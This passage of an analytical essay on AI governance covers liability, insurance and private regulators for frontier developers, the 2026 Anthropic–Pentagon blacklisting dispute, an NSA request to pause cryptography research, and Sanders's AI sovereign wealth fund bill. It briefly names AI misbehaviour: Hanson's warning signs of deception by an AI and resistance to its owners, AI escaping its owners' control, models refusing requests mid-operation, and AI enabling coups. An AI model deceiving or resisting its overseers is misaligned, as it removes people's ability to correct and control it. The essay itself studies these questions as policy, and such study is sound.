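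Many libertarians think Nozick conceded too much. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, replied in 1977 that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit." A government could justify almost any restriction by pointing to somebody's fear. Warren agrees, and adds that Nozick allows force even when nobody knows how large the risk is. This matters for AI because expert estimates of its dangers differ widely.

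Warren would instead ask whether someone has begun an aggressive action. Under this test, you may stop an armed robber from entering your home, but you may not break up a dinner of known robbers, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely. The test is clearer than a probability threshold, but Warren concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments." Training a frontier model is closer to such an experiment than to a robbery, since the developer does not intend to hurt anyone. Warren does think one may kill a mad scientist to save the world. But a developer whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster is very different from that scientist, so the state probably could not intervene under Warren's test.

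Others who argue from libertarian premises reach the opposite conclusion. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* that risking other people's property without being able to cover the loss is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft." On this view, a person who gambles with your savings has wronged you even if he wins.

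One commenter objected that this would punish people for harm they were only predicted to cause, and would give lawmakers discretion they could easily abuse. Another warned that anyone who wants to restrict liberty can invent an "externality," a cost that falls on outsiders. A third replied that pollution and contagious disease are real externalities, and that courts can distinguish them from imaginary ones. But courts do this with evidence of cause and effect, and the worst AI risks have no past cases to examine. Thierer, writing about existential risk in 2023, relied mainly on communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. This approach would avoid giving officials such discretion, but it would not bind a developer that refused to cooperate.

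### When liability works better than regulation

Libertarians who accept that the state may act on risk usually prefer liability to permits. A developer can then release a model without prior approval but must pay for any harm it causes. In principle, this makes the developer as careful as if the victims' losses were its own.

"Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, sets out when liability works. It has the advantage if companies know more than officials about the risks and the cost of reducing them. It is also cheap to run, because courts act only when someone has been hurt, while inspectors have to check every company. But it deters poorly if a company cannot pay for the full harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue successfully because the harm is hard to trace.

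Frontier developers know more about their own models, and serious accidents are rare, so Shavell's first two conditions favour liability. Tracing favours it only in some cases. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that victims can often trace harm from AI, unlike harm from greenhouse gases, to one company's system. This is plausible if a company's own agent breaks into a hospital's computers, but less so if a criminal secretly uses a model to plan an attack and nobody finds the conversation.

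The most serious problem is that a company might be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In the example above, the disaster would do $13 trillion of harm, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected harm of $1.3 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its expected liability is $100 million, about 8% of the expected harm. A safety measure that cost $200 million and removed the danger entirely would prevent far more expected harm than it cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it.

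Even 8% overstates what victims would receive. Much of the company's $1 trillion value reflects investors' hopes for future profit, which would vanish after such a disaster. American courts also tend to award less than $13 million for a death, because many states count mainly what the family has lost. Weil also points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more if ten million people die than if one million do.

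### What insurance changes

Drivers must usually carry insurance because they might be unable to pay for an accident they cause. Robin Hanson, an economist with libertarian leanings, proposed the same requirement in *Foom Liability* (2023) for AI that might rapidly improve itself and escape its owners' control. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, suggested that the most ambitious developers carry cover for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

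The larger amount would raise expected liability in our example only from $100 million to $110 million, because the company and its insurer could together pay $1.1 trillion. Full cover would require a policy for at least $12 trillion, but the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, have less than $1 trillion of capital combined.

Insurance may do more good by having someone other than the developer judge the risk. Under Weil's proposal, a developer could train or deploy a powerful model only after persuading an insurer to cover it, and the required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer does not share in the profits from a successful release, so it has less reason to be optimistic about the risk. It could inspect the developer's safeguards and charge less for better ones. But insurers price car insurance using data from millions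 of past accidents, and they have no comparable data for AI catastrophes.

This arrangement is also closer to a permit than its libertarian supporters might like, because the developer still needs an insurer's consent before it acts, and the state decides how much cover the developer must buy. The largest companies could afford a requirement of $10 billion, but one of $13 trillion would in effect be a ban. Competition among insurers does offer some protection, because a developer that one insurer refuses can go to another.

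A government may also limit liability when an industry cannot buy enough insurance. Congress did this for nuclear power companies in 1957 so that private firms would build reactors. American reactor operators now share a fund of roughly $16 billion for a serious accident, and the law limits their liability beyond that amount. AI companies could ask for a similar limit.

### Damages for near misses

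Weil's main answer to the judgment-proof company is to make it pay for disasters that almost happened. His proposal has two parts besides insurance.

The first is strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Today a victim of an AI accident usually has to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the model does not count as one. Courts already apply strict liability to activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil argues that judges could also apply it to training and releasing unpredictable AI systems, or that legislatures could tell them to.

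The second part is a new use of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose the release in our example also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that kills ten people, and the same defect would cause both events. Ordinary liability leaves about $1.2 billion of the expected harm uncovered. If a court would add $120 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company faces a 1 in 100 chance of paying that sum, an expected cost of $1.2 billion. This gives the company a financial reason to take the whole risk seriously, without anyone having to collect $13 trillion.

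| Arrangement | Company's and insurer's expected payment | Share of the $1.3 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100 million | 8% |
| Liability with $100 billion of insurance | $110 million | 8% |
| Liability with near-miss damages of $120 billion | $1.3 billion | 100% |
| Any of these, if the smaller accident never comes first and the disaster kills everyone | Nothing | 0% |

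In Hanson's version, damages would equal (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm done, M is a minimum amount, F is a factor greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception by the AI and resistance to its owners. If M is $1 million, H is $9 million and F is 3, an accident with four signs would cost the company $810 million. Companies could predict damages better with a formula than with a jury, but somebody has to choose F, and a small change in F greatly changes the damages when N is high.

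Near-miss damages have two weaknesses. First, the smaller accident in our example must be at least 12 times as likely as the disaster, or the necessary award would exceed the company's $1 trillion. Weil accepts that his approach would not work well if the people running AI companies expected few warnings. Second, a company might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for instance by blocking the particular misuse that led to the last lawsuit. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the risk of the large one. A jury would have to decide that technical question, on which experts would disagree.

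American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Ten deaths at $13 million each come to $130 million, so the $120 billion award would be more than 900 times the compensation. A statute that set out the formula in advance would give companies fair warning, but the award might still be unconstitutional.

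Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a "gap-filler" until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and broader punitive damages for uninsurable risks. It would ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

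Legislators proposed the simpler half of this programme in two 2025 bills, neither of which tried to charge companies for disasters that had not happened. A Rhode Island bill, which did not pass, would have made developers of powerful models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act to let people sue AI developers under product liability law.

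### Why no court can collect after extinction

If a disaster kills everyone, no one is left to bring or hear a lawsuit, so a company's expected liability for extinction is zero, however rich it is. Its staff have a strong personal reason to avoid such a disaster because they would die too, but people differ in how much danger they accept. Someone at the company who is willing to risk his own life for a great discovery would also be risking everyone else's.

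Compensation for extinction risk has to be paid beforehand, so under Soares's "apocalypse insurance" developers would pay each person now for the danger they create. One commenter estimated the bill from a forecast that AI had a 0.38% chance of destroying humanity before 2100. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and spread the cost over 77 years, which gave about $100 billion a year. This excludes the value of the lives themselves. At $13 million for each of 8 billion people, the bill would exceed $5 trillion a year, more than any company could pay.

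The scheme would then amount to a ban, even on a project with a 0.38% chance of ending the world and a 99% chance of making it wonderful. Many people would think that the right result, since they never consented to the risk. But the charge depends entirely on the forecast, and no market or court can show that 0.38% is a better estimate than 0.01% or 10%. Whoever chose the number would have the power to decide whether a project went ahead, which is what libertarians dislike about permits. Soares replied that he had not been offering a finished policy. He was arguing that a society that lets developers impose such a risk without paying for it is breaking the rules that markets depend on.

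### Private regulators

Some classical liberals want to keep safety rules but not have officials write them. "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance" (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments make developers, a group that includes Clark's company, buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to achieve them.

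Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposes voluntary certification for developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get a "safe harbor": victims could not sue them when someone else misused their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it if the developer broke the body's rules. Ball would prefer a single federal scheme, but states could start their own.

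Ball and Weil both want an alternative to permits, but Weil would increase liability to make developers careful, while Ball offers relief from it as a reward. If our example involved misuse, the public would lose very little from the safe harbor in the catastrophic case, where liability covers only 8% of the expected harm. A few sound safety rules could easily be worth more. The exchange is worse for someone who loses $50,000 to a fraudster using a certified model, because the developer could have paid that person in full and no longer has to.

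Competition between private regulators can also weaken them, because developers may choose the most lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. This is regulatory capture of a private regulator rather than a public one. To guard against it, the government can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose results are poor, which should work for frequent accidents such as car crashes.

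Judging private regulators by their results works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator approves models that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and another approves models ten times as dangerous. After 20 releases each, there is still a 98% chance that the worse regulator has had no disaster. The government could tell them apart only by examining their methods, which would require its own experts. A private system might still adapt faster than an agency, but the state would have to understand the technology either way.

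California's SB 813 proposed something close to Ball's plan in 2025. As first drafted, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Critics saw this as a shield for AI companies, and the bill stalled in the state Senate. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would have protected developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published certain facts about their models. Illinois legislators did pass a bill in June 2026 that requires an independent audit, but it gives developers no such protection.

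### The state as a "tragic necessity"

*Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) explains the political philosophy behind Ball's proposal. He describes himself as a classical liberal who sees the state as "a kind of tragic necessity," which people must tolerate because they can imagine no civilisation surviving without it. He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including rules on discrimination, misinformation and jobs. He also dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms, which is one reason he does not rely on lawsuits.

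Ball makes an exception for catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI, such as a cyberattack on power plants. He argues that defence against mass destruction is a main reason for having a state, and that markets do not give companies enough reason to prevent it. In his example, an attack using an Anthropic model does $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion, so victims could recover at most 16% of their losses. Ball is sceptical that AI will try to kill everyone of its own accord, so his case for regulation does not depend on the most disputed forecasts.

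*AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, an essay in Compact, a magazine critical of free-market orthodoxy, argues that classical liberalism no longer fits the AI industry. Classical liberals want the state to leave companies alone because they believe competition makes everyone richer and intervention leads towards tyranny. But some AI industry leaders say their products may create a permanent underclass. According to the essay, many in the industry also believe they are building an instrument of world government, an idea it traces to Bostrom. If they are right, leaving the companies alone would let a few people remake the world from above, which is what classical liberals fear from the state.

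The essay cited as an example Ball's remark that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilisation possible, which he said intrigued him as a liberal and frightened him as a conservative. Ball answered that he does not expect a single AI to rule the world. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which he said had a good result even though much of the change "was done to people rather than by them". He granted that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

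His answer deals with the prediction of world government better than with the problem of consent. Later generations were glad of the Industrial Revolution, but they could not consent on behalf of the workers it ruined, and a good outcome does not show that the gamble was fair to those who lost. Still, the essay does not show that a government would be more likely than a company to ask for consent. Ball most fears that security officials will take control of frontier AI and keep it from the public once they see its military value. He therefore wants private bodies to stand between the state and the developers, and he cites the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of what officials may do without such bodies.

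## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute: government pressure on a developer

The dispute that Ball cites began over two contract clauses. Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a human decision. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted both clauses removed. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. No AI statute gave officials that power, so they relied mainly on government purchasing laws.

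### From a contract clause to a blacklist

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always included the two bans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

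In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address."

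The Pentagon has said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the clauses would have barely constrained it at the time. But a later secretary could decide otherwise, and only a contract or a law would then prevent those uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's wording. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions or designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences"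 if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here," in an email about the latest contract draft.

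### The legal levers

Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help the military move to another supplier. A supply-chain designation also stops other contractors from building the supplier's product into what they sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes.

| Lever | What officials can do | Main limit | What happened in 2026 |
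|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Choose another supplier or set contract terms | Contracting rules and the First Amendment | Hegseth required "any lawful use" in AI contracts |
| Section 3252 (enacted 2011) | Exclude a supplier from national security systems | The risk must be that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | Hegseth designated Anthropic, and Lin struck the designation down |
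| Section 4713 (enacted 2018) | Exclude a supplier from an agency's purchases of information technology | The risk may come from "any person," and the supplier gets notice first unless the matter is urgent | Hegseth designated Anthropic, and an appeals court upheld the designation |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | The company must be capable of filling the order | Hegseth threatened to use it but did not |

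Neither designation statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for that order.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War and has renewed most of it every few years since. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. He can also fund extra production and demand information from an industry. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, which limits its use for nationalising a developer.

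Presidents have used the Act broadly. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, although the company had already started the work. In 2023 Biden used the information power to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025.

The Pentagon could have issued Anthropic either of two orders. The first would have demanded the version of Claude the military already had, without the two clauses. This would have required no engineering, because the clauses were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Federal regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale," so Anthropic could have argued that the clauses were such terms. The government could have answered that Anthropic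 already varied its terms for the military, and that a supplier cannot use its contract terms to avoid a defence order.

The Pentagon could also have demanded a retrained Claude that refused fewer requests. The regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model with different behaviour is arguably a new product. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing it to change what Claude will write compels speech. In the nearest precedent, the FBI asked a court in 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, which left the question unresolved. The Act therefore probably supports an order for an existing model better than an order to alter one, but no court has ruled on either.

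Lin thought the threat to use the Act undermined the designation, because a company essential to national security can hardly be a danger to it. The two are compatible, since an army can need a product and distrust its maker, and heavy dependence makes the distrust more serious. But this does not explain why the Pentagon kept negotiating a new contract after the designation. Lawfare, a website on national security law, granted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability, but concluded that the designation went beyond the statute.

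### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin heard the rest of the case in San Francisco and temporarily blocked the sanctions on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

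In her final ruling, on 27 August, the judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the sanctions. The government then had to prove it would have imposed them anyway. Michael's memo helped Anthropic because it cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The Pentagon had also accepted the same two bans for two years without calling them a security risk.

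The government's best evidence on this point is that Hegseth's ultimatum threatening the designation came two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests that the contract terms mattered to Hegseth as well as the publicity. Lin answered that Amodei had already written and spoken publicly about the issue, and that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the disagreement reached the press.

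Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, because a supplier that openly insists on its terms is not a saboteur. The memo had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

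The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1 and rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

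A model could fail in this way without any interference from its developer, because training alone can make it refuse a request. Evidence that Anthropic cannot reach installed models therefore does not resolve Katsas's worry, but the worry applies to every developer that trains a model to refuse anything. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that also fits Claude's competitors.

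The Pentagon argues that the two designations have different statutes, scopes and procedures, according to MLex (2026), which explains how courts could reject one and uphold the other. The courts still disagree about whether the government retaliated. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Kevin Frazier, Thierer's co-author on the state-law moratorium, objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take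 the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The court had not announced a decision by late November. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and its contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Other agencies could still buy Claude, and several were already working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced cyberattack abilities. News outlets had reported in the spring that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Mythos.

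### Should a supplier limit what an army may do?

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that voters choose a president and a Congress to decide how the country defends itself, and that nobody elected Amodei. In their view, a company that sells a weapon and keeps a say over its lawful uses has taken over part of that decision. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company," according to MeriTalk. The argument becomes stronger as the number of suppliers falls. If the only three companies with frontier models all adopted the same ban, their terms would bind the army much as a statute does, but voters could not repeal them.

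Some facts support this view. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. No commander would want to depend on such a call. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

But the Pentagon did have other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei so on 24 February, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the 27th. A buyer with alternatives can decline a seller's terms. The argument about democratic control justifies declining them, and perhaps barring Claude from military systems where it might fail, but it does not justify telling a company that makes army boots to stop using Claude for its payroll.

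One of the Pentagon's defenders accepts part of this. "A company may criticize the government and decline its business," writes Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration. But Thayer argues that a vendor the military relies on cannot also keep control over lawful uses. The Cato Institute joined civil liberties groups in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic, and Ball signed a separate brief for the company. Libertarians who oppose nearly all rules for AI developers could support Anthropic without contradicting themselves, because they were defending its freedom to refuse a sale.

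### Refusal as a check on the state

The opposing argument is that state power over AI itself threatens liberty. It starts from the observation that rulers need help. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the point to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs to persuade those people to help seize power.

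The same is true of surveillance. Suppose 330 million Americans each write 3,000 words a day in messages and emails. A clerk reading 250 words a minute for eight hours could cover 40 people, so the government would need more than 8 million clerks, and any of them could refuse or talk to a newspaper. A small AI model that costs ten cents per million tokens (word fragments) could read it all for about $130,000 a day. Officials usually need a warrant to collect private messages, but they have bought location data from commercial brokers without one, which is the kind of legal gap that concerned Amodei.

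If AI replaces the clerks, the developer may be one of the few parties left who can refuse. A state that can conscript the developer's models removes that check too. Anthropic can refuse only before delivery, because it cannot alter or withdraw a model once the military has installed it. After that, the only refusals left are those trained into the model, and Katsas feared these would make an operation fail.

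The dispute only partly supports the argument that developers can check government power by refusing to cooperate. The government never forced Anthropic to supply Claude, and it could still get AI from competitors who were willing to sell. One company's refusal is a weak check in such a market, and anyone can run a freely downloadable model without its developer's permission. The executives who make these decisions are also unaccountable. Amodei opposed domestic surveillance, but another executive might refuse to help a lawful government defend itself, or use the models to gain power himself. Anthropic also had its own interests at stake, including a reputation for caution and a planned public share offering.

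The sanctions matter more to the argument than the unused threat of conscription. Anthropic estimated that they would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company can be legally free to refuse and still comply because refusal might ruin it. People who define freedom as not living under another's unchecked power would object to such pressure even if the government never carried out the threat.

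Congress could address both concerns by setting legal limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Elected officials would then decide, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei could change the rule alone. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but a defense secretary can rewrite it.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Officials can also influence developers without invoking a statute. On 3 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. The NSA had reportedly made the request weeks earlier, after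 the companies' models found weaknesses that the companies had not published.

The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had told the government about them, restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency's exact request is therefore uncertain.

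Some request was justified, because a published method of breaking encryption could expose people who never agreed to the risk. A voluntary pause is the mildest way to prevent that, and the NSA has used this approach before. Around 1980 it worried about academic papers on cryptography, and in 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed that researchers send the NSA their papers before publication. Researchers could decline, or publish against the agency's advice.

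In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten sanctions to suppress speech. The reports about the NSA do not describe any threat. But the NSA is part of the department that blacklisted Anthropic nine months earlier, so a developer might reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime" in some ways.

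### What legality, notice and review would add

An AI statute would have to name the official who may act, the danger that justifies acting and the measures allowed. For example, it could let the NSA delay publication of an attack on a widely used cipher for 60 days without letting it supervise a laboratory's whole research programme. An informal request has no such limits, and outsiders cannot tell whether its scope has grown. Hegseth's order to contractors shows how far an official may go without such limits.

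Notice before the designation would have corrected a factual mistake. Michael's memo relied heavily on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with Claude remotely, and a single meeting with engineers could have settled whether it could. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a letter about the designation on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a Chinese military company, but the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon repeated the procedure.

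Court review is slower and depends on what the legislature wrote. The Pentagon removed Claude while the case was still in progress, so a final victory for Anthropic would come after much of the damage was done. The 2018 law provided for review, and Anthropic lost. If Congress lets an official exclude a supplier because "any person" might manipulate its product, judges have little to enforce. Requiring evidence of bad intent would give them more to enforce, though it would also protect a supplier whose honest incompetence endangered soldiers. Congress could leave such suppliers to ordinary purchasing decisions.

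Secret requests are harder to review, because publishing one about a broken cipher could help attackers. Congress could create a closed court, like the one that has approved foreign intelligence surveillance since 1978. Between 1979 and 2012 that court rejected about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications. Its defenders say the number is low because officials withdraw or revise weak applications before a ruling, while critics say it is low because usually only the government appears at hearings. A developer ordered to stop its research would know about the order and could send a lawyer to oppose it.

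## Half public ownership: the Sanders sovereign wealth fund bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who calls himself a democratic socialist, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would require every large American AI company to give the federal government half its stock. A public commission would vote the shares, and the income would go to the population. As half owner, the government could influence the companies from the inside without having to issue orders. The bill combines two independent claims, that the public should share in the wealth from AI and that it should share in the control.

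### Which companies would pay, and how

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers more than the largest AI companies, which Sanders describes as his targets. It applies to any company with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Because the revenue threshold is based on sales rather than profit, a company that loses money could still owe the tax. Nvidia would owe it for its chips, and a maker of self-driving tractors might also owe it.

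A company with other businesses, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and only that part would owe the tax. AT&T took almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

Companies would pay in new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares that issues another 100 to the Treasury, which then holds half of the 200. Existing shareholders keep their shares and the company spends no cash, but someone who owned 10% of the company now owns 5%.

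A company would owe the fund more stock every time it issued shares, even to its own employees, though Sanders describes the tax as one-time. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half owned by the fund, sells new shares to raise $100 billion for chips. The company is now worth $1.1 trillion and must give the fund enough free shares to keep its stake at 50%, so that stake grows from $500 billion to $550 billion. The new investors hold $100 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $450 billion, $50 billion less than before.

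The rule prevents a company from shrinking the public's share by issuing stock to friendly investors. But it also works like a 50% tax on raising money, in an industry that needs huge sums for computing. The bill could instead have let the fund's percentage fall whenever outsiders paid a fair price, because the fund's stake would still be worth $500 billion.

### What half the votes would control

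A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than four from one party. Members could not own AI stock, and they could not work for a covered company for five years after leaving.

Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of nominees for four of the seven commission seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. They would have to consult the minority party on only five seats, so a party that held both chambers could choose every candidate, although the senator's office says the nominees would come from a bipartisan list. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove similarly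 protected members of other agencies while their lawsuits continued.

The commission would place directors on each company's board "in the largest number" its shares allow. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. The bill does not rank these goals, although a decision that makes a model safer may well eliminate jobs or lose money.

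In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate speech given before the bill's text came out, Sanders (2026) promised "equal representation" on each board and the power to block harmful decisions. The bill's text guarantees neither, so the fund's power would depend on ordinary company law. With exactly half the votes, the fund could defeat a merger or anything else that needs a majority of shareholders. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a model or dismiss staff, so the fund would need enough directors to stop those decisions.

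The fund might cast more than half of the votes, because many shareholders do not vote. If the owners of a tenth of the private shares did not vote, the fund would cast 50 of every 95 votes. A majority of the votes cast can elect the whole board at most American companies. Depending on turnout and each company's rules, the government could have a limited veto or full control.

Sanders has also said that the public must be able to slow AI down, but another clause makes this difficult. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. Slowing every developer at once would arguably break this rule, and if the commission slowed only OpenAI, customers could move to Google. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when all the government's directors have the same goals. People who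 fear a race between developers would see such coordination as the best reason to have the fund.

### Where the thousand dollars would come from

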